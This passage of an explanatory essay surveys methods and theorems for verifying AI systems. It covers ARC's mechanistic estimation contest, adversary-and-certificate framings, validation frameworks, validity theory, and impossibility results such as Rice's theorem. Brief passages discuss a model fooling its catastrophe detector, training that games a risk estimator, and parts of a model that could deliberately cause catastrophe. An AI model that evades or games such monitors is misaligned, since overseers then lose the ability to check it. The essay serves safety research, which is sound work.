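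| Method | Public Phase 1 score (× 10<sup>−7</sup>) |
| --- | --- |
| Plain random sampling | 6.47 |
| Fixed, evenly spread inputs (skye_nygaard) | 1.55 |
| Fixed inputs with a mechanistic correction (Team Puffi) | 0.91 |
| Mechanistic estimate (Team Puffi) | 16.5 |

Team Puffi's mechanistic estimate improved on earlier ones. In the team's tests, its error was 77% lower than that of a version of ARC's method, but still about eight times that of an estimate from evenly spread inputs. On the public leaderboard, it also did worse than plain random sampling, the standard of comparison in the matching sampling principle.

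This doesn't refute the principle, which is only that a good enough estimator exists. Nor does it contradict ARC's theorem, which applies to wide networks of fixed depth, because 32 layers is deep for a width of 256. But ARC expected the best methods to avoid sampling, and so far they haven't. The scores are also provisional. The organisers removed two unexplained entries from the top of the public leaderboard and were still re-evaluating Phase 1 entries on new networks when Phase 2 opened.

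Evenly spread inputs may be close to their limit. According to jamesrahenry, one participant proved that no fixed set of about 66,000 positively weighted inputs could improve on the best known set by more than about 0.02%, by a theoretical measure of error. Further progress has to come from more efficient computation or from using the network's weights. Many of the sampling entries already did the latter, for example to skip neurons that almost never become active.

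Mixtures of the two approaches look promising. Team Puffi used a mechanistic estimate of the ninth layer to correct its sampled result for the last one, and reported that this reduced the squared error by 17.6%. In Phase 2, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that takes 75% of its answer from a mechanistic estimate and 25% from sampling. To see why this can help, suppose the first has a squared error of 1, the second has a squared error of 3, and the errors are unrelated. The mixture then has a squared error of

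0.75<sup>2</sup> × 1 + 0.25<sup>2</sup> × 3 = 0.75,

which is better than either alone. The entry reports an improvement of about 25% over its baseline on public test networks. As with two audits, the gain depends on the methods making different mistakes.

Phase 2 uses networks that are 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and it accepts entries until 17 October 2026. AIcrowd says it made the networks wider and shallower to give methods like ARC's a better chance. That is sensible if the aim is to develop such methods, but it means that a win for a mechanistic method in Phase 2 would not show whether these methods can handle the depth at which they failed in Phase 1.

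### The property, the distribution and the advice

A mechanistic estimate would help with several problems that all three methods share. It averages over all of D, so nobody has to choose which situations to try. It can assign a probability to a failure that no test has produced. It also gives researchers a demanding test of faithfulness, since an explanation that omits an important component should produce the wrong number.

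This approach does not ensure that D is the right input distribution. D is a formula for random networks, but for a chatbot it is whatever people type, and the correct answers depend on facts about the world. To estimate how often a model names the right capital city, an estimator needs the right answers and how often people ask about each country, as well as the model's weights. ARC accepts that the explanation has to cover the structure of D as well as that of the model, but its results so far are for input distributions that are known exactly.

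Being able to estimate tiny probabilities would make a wrong D less harmful. If no situation is more than k times as common in use as it is in D, the failure rate in use can be at most

k · μ.

Suppose developers choose a very broad D and find that μ is 10<sup>−12</sup>, a value too small for sampling ever to establish. Even if some situations are a million times as common in use as in D, the failure rate is at most one in a million. The argument fails against an attacker who has found one harmful prompt and sends it every time, because k is then enormous.

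The method also takes the property as an input. ARC's plan for training safe models uses a catastrophe detector, which serves much the same purpose as the slow overseer model in Christiano's earlier proposal and can likewise miss harm. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it, and treats this as a separate problem.

The advice might also be wrong, since the principle doesn't require the estimator to check it. ARC replies that the version with an explaining algorithm already guarantees accuracy on average over the randomness in training. It also argues that some true advice can't be checked without a lot of computation. For example, if training tried many sets of weights and kept an unusually unlucky one, the explaining algorithm could detect and report this but couldn't give a short proof of it. The reply works if developers run the explaining algorithm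 themselves. It does little for a regulator who receives a model and its advice from a company, since checking the advice could take far more computation than sampling.

The guarantee is also an average over randomly chosen contexts, and ARC says it doesn't cover questions chosen by an adversary. Yet in ARC's plan, one process searches for the inputs with the highest estimated risk while another changes the model to lower that estimate. The second process could lower the estimate by making the model safer, or by moving it towards weights for which the estimate is too low. An estimator that is accurate on average over ordinary training runs might not stay accurate when the model is trained to lower its estimates, so ARC would need a stronger guarantee for training than for measuring a finished model.

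## Other attempts at a unifying account, and theorems that limit them

ARC compares samples, explanations and proofs by how accurately each estimates the same number. Other researchers have looked for common ground in the search for a bad input, a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, a list of unsolved problems, and the theory of psychological tests. A full account would help with five problems that arise in every check: stating the right property, simplifying the system without losing what matters, covering enough situations, matching the conditions of real use, and knowing whether the tools work.

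### An adversary and a certificate

Paul Christiano's 2018 comparison of adversarial training, verification and transparency links the first two. An adversary looks for an input on which the model causes a catastrophe, and a *certificate* shows that no such input exists. The simplest certificate lists every possible input and shows that the model behaves well on each, so its length grows exponentially with the size of the input.

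Oddly, giving the adversary more kinds of attack can make the certificate shorter. Suppose an email assistant has 30 risky permissions in ten groups of three, and its software never switches on two permissions from the same group. An engineer wants to prove that no more than 15 are ever on at once. A list would need 2<sup>30</sup> entries, or about a billion. Instead, let x<sub>i</sub> be 1 if permission i is on and 0 if it is off. For any two permissions in the same group,

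x<sub>i</sub> + x<sub>j</sub> ≤ 1.

There are 30 such inequalities, and each permission appears in two of them. Adding them up shows that twice the total is at most 30, so the total is at most 15.

This proof doesn't use the fact that a permission is either on or off, so it also covers an adversary who can switch permissions half on. That adversary reaches 15 by switching every permission half on. The real maximum is ten, one per group, but the short certificate can't prove this limit because the limit would also have to hold for the impossible half-on attack. Interval analysis failed on the two-neuron network for the same reason. Including impossible attacks can cause false alarms but never hides a real failure.

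Christiano thought this might also reduce the need for a specification. Developers would take a checker that detects catastrophes, extend it to the impossible attacks, and look for an attack that triggers it. He expected the result to have a statistical meaning rather than be an ordinary proof. Extending the checker is difficult because nobody knows how it should classify a half-sent email.

He also gave a reason why adversarial training alone may fall short. Suppose it takes 2<sup>N</sup> seconds to find the Nth failure. Testers who search for 12 days will find 20 failures. Customers who together use the product for a thousand times as long will find 30, including ten that the testers never saw.

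Transparency, his word for interpretability, fits the pairing less well because it is neither a search nor a proof. He argues that training can make a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. Any part intelligent enough to cause a catastrophe deliberately must therefore already be active on that data, even if it behaves well there. Researchers could look for it on ordinary data, without guessing the input that would set it off.

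If this is right, it removes much of the coverage problem for deliberate failures, though not for ordinary mistakes. Researchers must still recognise the dangerous part, and a critic replied that nobody could guarantee they would. Christiano himself warned that developers who keep training away the failures they understand may be left with failures they don't. Explanations can also support the other two methods. An adversary can use them to decide where to look, and they can shorten a certificate, as in the proofs about finding the largest of four numbers.

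### One model for several tasks

The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) treats finding failures, estimating the probability of failure, reachability analysis, explanation and runtime monitoring as tasks within one framework.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes a model of this kind. At each step the world is in a state s, and the system receives an observation o and chooses an action a with probability π(a | o). Chance events x, called *disturbances*, follow a distribution d(x | s) that may depend on the state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, observations, actions and disturbances, and a function f gives each trajectory a safety score.

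For example, suppose a drone hovers three metres above the ground. Each second, a gust moves it down one metre with probability 10%, up one metre with probability 10%, and otherwise leaves it in place. The drone fails if it touches the ground within three seconds.

| Task | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure search | Which gusts cause a crash? | Down, down, down |
| Failure probability | How often does it crash? | 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or once in 1,000 flights |
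| Reachability | What heights can it reach? | 1 to 5 metres after two seconds, 0 to 6 after three |
| Explanation | What do the crashes have in common? | Every gust is downward |
| Runtime monitoring | When should it raise an alarm? | For example, at a height of one metre |

The reachability result proves that the drone is safe for two seconds, but all five answers depend on the same description of the wind. If a real gust can push the drone down two metres, the drone can crash within two seconds and the proof doesn't apply to it. If downward gusts have a probability of 20%, crashes are eight times as common.

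Someone therefore has to supply a good model of the system and its surroundings before any of these algorithms can help. A Stanford University course on the same subject, *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*, begins by fitting a model, validating it and specifying the property. In *Software Testing and Analysis*, Pezzè and Young (2008) call a comparison between two descriptions "verification" and a comparison with people's actual needs "validation". By these definitions, much of what the validation algorithms do is verification, because it compares a model with a specification.

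For a chatbot, d(x | s) would give the probability of each message a user might send next. Developers can at best approximate this distribution with samples, such as OpenAI's replayed conversations.

The framework also covers little of interpretability in the sense of circuits and features, because it models a system only as a rule for choosing actions. A network that has memorised the link from Dallas to Austin and one that first works out that Dallas is in Texas count as the same system if they give the same answers. The framework can support explanations of when a system fails, but it cannot express whether an account of the network's internal steps is faithful.

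### The Verified AI challenges

Verified AI is a research programme that specialists in formal methods have pursued since 2016. They start from three things a verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property to check. They list five challenges: modelling the environment, specifying the property, modelling systems that learn, building verification tools that can handle them, and designing systems to be correct from the start.

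One of their suggestions is to specify the behaviour of the whole system when nobody can define a property for a single component. A car's camera software should recognise pedestrians, but nobody can define mathematically how a pedestrian looks. Engineers can instead state a property of the whole car, such as keeping a safe distance from every object, and work out what that requires of the camera software. At 60 km/h on a dry road with a grip of 0.7, the car needs about 20 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. The software must therefore detect any obstacle before the car is within 20 metres of it, while a mistake about something 100 metres away may not matter.

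They also suggest finding the weakest assumption about the environment that makes the property true. If the car travels at 60 km/h and sees obstacles 50 metres ahead, the braking formula gives

μ ≥ v²/(2gd) ≈ 0.28.

Engineers therefore know that the car has to monitor the grip. As long as the grip stays above 0.28, the car is in the conditions that the proof covers, which helps with representativeness.

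However, a model of the environment can be too cautious. If it allows other drivers to do anything at all, an accident is always possible and the verifier keeps raising false alarms. The programme recommends using probabilities where engineers can estimate them reliably and considering the worst case elsewhere. For coverage, it recommends varying meaningful features, such as the time of day or the colour of a car, instead of individual pixels.

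Much of this applies to evaluation, and the researchers count simulation as a formal method when a precise specification guides it. They give interpretability a smaller role, mainly to simplify a model or find errors in it, and don't say when an explanation is correct. Working backwards from the whole system helps less with a chatbot, because "the conversation does no harm" is as hard to define as "this reply is harmless".

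### A test result as a premise

Most specialists in educational and psychological testing now use "valid" to describe an interpretation of test results for a particular use, rather than the test itself, as they once did. Michael Kane developed an influential version of this view, in which a test result is a premise, a decision is the conclusion, and validation means checking the steps between them.

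Suppose the email assistant leaks something in three of 1,000 test requests, and the company decides to release it. The argument has four steps:

1. *Scoring.* The scorer counted the leaks correctly.
2. *Generalisation.* Other requests of the same kind would have produced a similar rate.
3. *Extrapolation.* The rate in real use will be similar too.
4. *Decision.* A leak in 0.3% of requests is acceptable.

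The same steps apply to a proof. The premise is that the verifier reported success, and the scoring step depends on whether the verifier is sound. The proof covers every input in the stated set, so the company doesn't need to generalise within that set, but it still has to justify the extrapolation and the decision. An explanation needs all four steps (scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision) and a fifth, from the mechanism to the behaviour it should produce.

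Validity theorists also describe two general ways a measure can fail. It can leave out part of the property it is meant to measure, or it can respond to something irrelevant. Both ideas apply unchanged to evaluation, interpretability and formal verification. A rule against copying confidential text word for word leaves out paraphrases, whether a scorer or a verifier applies it. A probe meant to detect deception responds to something irrelevant if it detects the instruction to deceive instead.

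Their approach accommodates all five problems but supplies little of the mathematics. It requires the company to justify extrapolation but doesn't specify how, so a reviewer still has to judge whether the argument is strong enough. Safety cases have the same strength and weakness. Evidence from human tests may also not carry over to language models. A person who passes a difficult law exam can almost certainly count the letters in a word, but a language model that passes it may not be able to.

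| Problem | Adversary and certificate | Common validation framework | Verified AI | Validity as an argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property | Relies on an overseer that recognises catastrophes | Needs a safety score in advance | Derives some requirements from a rule for the whole system | Describes ways to measure the wrong thing |
| Abstraction | Shows why extra attacks are a safe simplification | Needs an accurate model in advance | Treats it as an open challenge | Requires a justification but gives no method |
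| Coverage | Its main subject | Search, sampling and reachability | Search over meaningful features | Requires a justification but gives no method |
| Representativeness | The set of attacks must include real situations | Depends on the model, with monitoring as a safeguard | Finds assumptions that the system can monitor | Makes it a separate step |
| Tool reliability | People can check a certificate but not a failed search | Not part of the model | Some verifiers supply proofs | Makes it part of scoring |

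The first three approaches work best once people have a property and a model. Validity theory is most useful at the start and end of a check, where there is less mathematics to rely on.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem (1953) shows that some kinds of program checking are impossible. If some programs have a certain property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written, and applies to programs in a general-purpose language with no limit on their time or memory.

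To prove this, suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program ever emails a secret file. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program that runs M on w and then emails the file. The new program emails the file only if M finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes on any input, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

Rice's theorem has little bearing on a single fixed neural network. A network that performs a fixed number of operations on an input of limited length always finishes, and on a real computer it has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. This is impractical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments and prompts of 1,000 fragments give 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible prompts. But Rice's theorem concerns what is impossible even with unlimited computation.

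The theorem applies if an AI system can run any program a user sends, with unlimited time and memory. No algorithm could then predict, for every such program, whether the system would ever email the file. A strict limit on time and memory for each request makes the question decidable again, though answering it might take a great deal of computation.

The theorem rules out a verifier that is always right, always gives a definite answer and works on every program. A verifier can still prove things about particular programs, for example that a program that only returns 0 never emails anything. A sound verifier can also exist for any language if it can return "don't know".

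### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

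If an AI system A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question, we can write a program G that runs A on the question of whether G will finish. G then runs forever if A answers yes, and stops otherwise. If A is safe, it can't answer yes, because that answer would be false, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can prove this by the same reasoning, but A can never answer yes, so it isn't an AGI.

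The full proof also covers systems that may run forever or answer at random. In a version for finite problems, for any time limit of T steps, some program provably doesn't finish in that time, but a safe A that runs for slightly fewer than T steps has to answer "don't know" about it. A system that always finishes also has to abstain on some program that provably stops at least 99% of the time, even if its probabilities may be off by up to 0.25.

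The definitions limit what this result means for AI safety. A chatbot that gives accurate instructions for building a weapon counts as "safe", as does one that answers "don't know" to everything. A system that outperformed people on every practical task would still not count as an AGI if it couldn't answer the question about G. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions may be useful in practice and that the systems they consider could still solve a vast number of other problems.

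The human's advantage comes from the way Panigrahy and Sharan set up the problem. A person would be in the same position as A if the program asked her whether it would finish and then did the opposite. If she never makes false claims, she can't say that it will stop, though everyone who trusts her knows that it will. The theorem concerns what a truthful system can say about programs that consult it, and Panigrahy and Sharan don't argue that people reason better than machines in general. It also doesn't rule out verifying that the system is safe, since the human's proof begins by assuming that it is.

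### The claim about self-modifying systems

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the much broader argument that no algorithm can certify that a truly general AI system will remain safe. He calls a system general if it can compute anything a computer can, given unlimited resources, and can keep modifying itself without restriction. Under this definition, a system that could do every human job but never changed its own behaviour would count as narrow. He accepts that a fixed finite system is decidable, and that his results don't show that any actual system is unsafe.

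He describes self-modification as a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its status, safe or unsafe, stays the same after one step. This is Rice's theorem applied to a new property. He then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program *already known to be safe* will be safe after the next step.

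That doesn't follow, as his own example shows. In it, a program has the desired property if it answers every input, and each step replaces the program with one that can answer only input 0. The next version always lacks the property, so an algorithm that always prints "it won't be safe" is right about every program known to be safe. The original theorem still holds here, because deciding whether a step preserves a program's status requires finding out whether the program was safe to begin with.

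Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that lasting safety can be certified only if a system's behaviour eventually stops changing. In the following counterexample, a program is again safe if it always answers. Each new version first computes the old version's answer to input 0. If that answer is 0, the new version never answers anything. Otherwise, it adds 1 to all the old answers. This rule meets the conditions of his theorem, because it makes some safe programs unsafe. But if the first program returns x + 1, where x is any whole number from 0 upwards, the later versions return x + 2, x + 3 and so on. They never stop changing, and it is easy to prove that every one of them always answers.

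Some rules for self-modification make it undecidable whether a safe program will stay safe, for example if each new version first runs an arbitrary program chosen by the old one. So no verifier can decide every case of unrestricted self-modification, but this doesn't rule out verifying programs that change in more limited ways.

He also shows that any test with a finite list of inputs can certify a system that fails everywhere else, by constructing a system that behaves well on exactly the listed inputs. The result is correct, but it applies only when the list is fixed in advance and the verifier judges by behaviour alone. A tester who chooses inputs at random after the system is fixed can still use the 3/n rule to bound the failure rate. A verifier that analyses the network itself can cover inputs nobody has tried.

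### Verifying only systems designed for it

Omohundro's point that developers can build systems that are easy to verify is an obvious reply to all these theorems. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a version that Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025, which would restrict AI systems to machines that always finish running.

He answers with Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. In his view, checking one finite machine therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the guarantee has to hold for whatever configuration comes next. He adds that checking even one finite machine can take impractically long in the worst case.

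A developer doesn't need a method that settles every statement about every machine. The company with the email assistant needs to prove one rule about the machines it uses, and it can choose a design that makes the proof short. Proving that the program always finishes isn't enough, because it could still leak a file before it stops.

The same approach can work for a system that modifies itself. Suppose the first version obeys the rule, and a fixed checker accepts a change only if it comes with a valid proof that the new version will also obey the rule and leave the checker in place. Then every later version obeys the rule. As in Omohundro's scheme, the checker can be a simple program. This weakens another of Gumbau Mezquita's arguments, that only a general AI system can adequately supervise another.

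He considers this arrangement, which computer scientists call *proof-carrying code*, and objects that the system would have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too long. He is right, and some such loss is unavoidable in a general-purpose language. But the theorems don't determine how large the loss would be. It might be so small that a company would hardly notice it, or so large that the system could no longer do anything useful.

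That depends on engineering, and so far the results are modest. Christiano pointed out that developers can train a model to be easier to verify, which may help most when the property is easy to satisfy by a wide margin. Certified training does this, but only for small image classifiers, and it makes them less accurate. If a model is too hard to verify, developers can still put a verified filter or backup controller around it.
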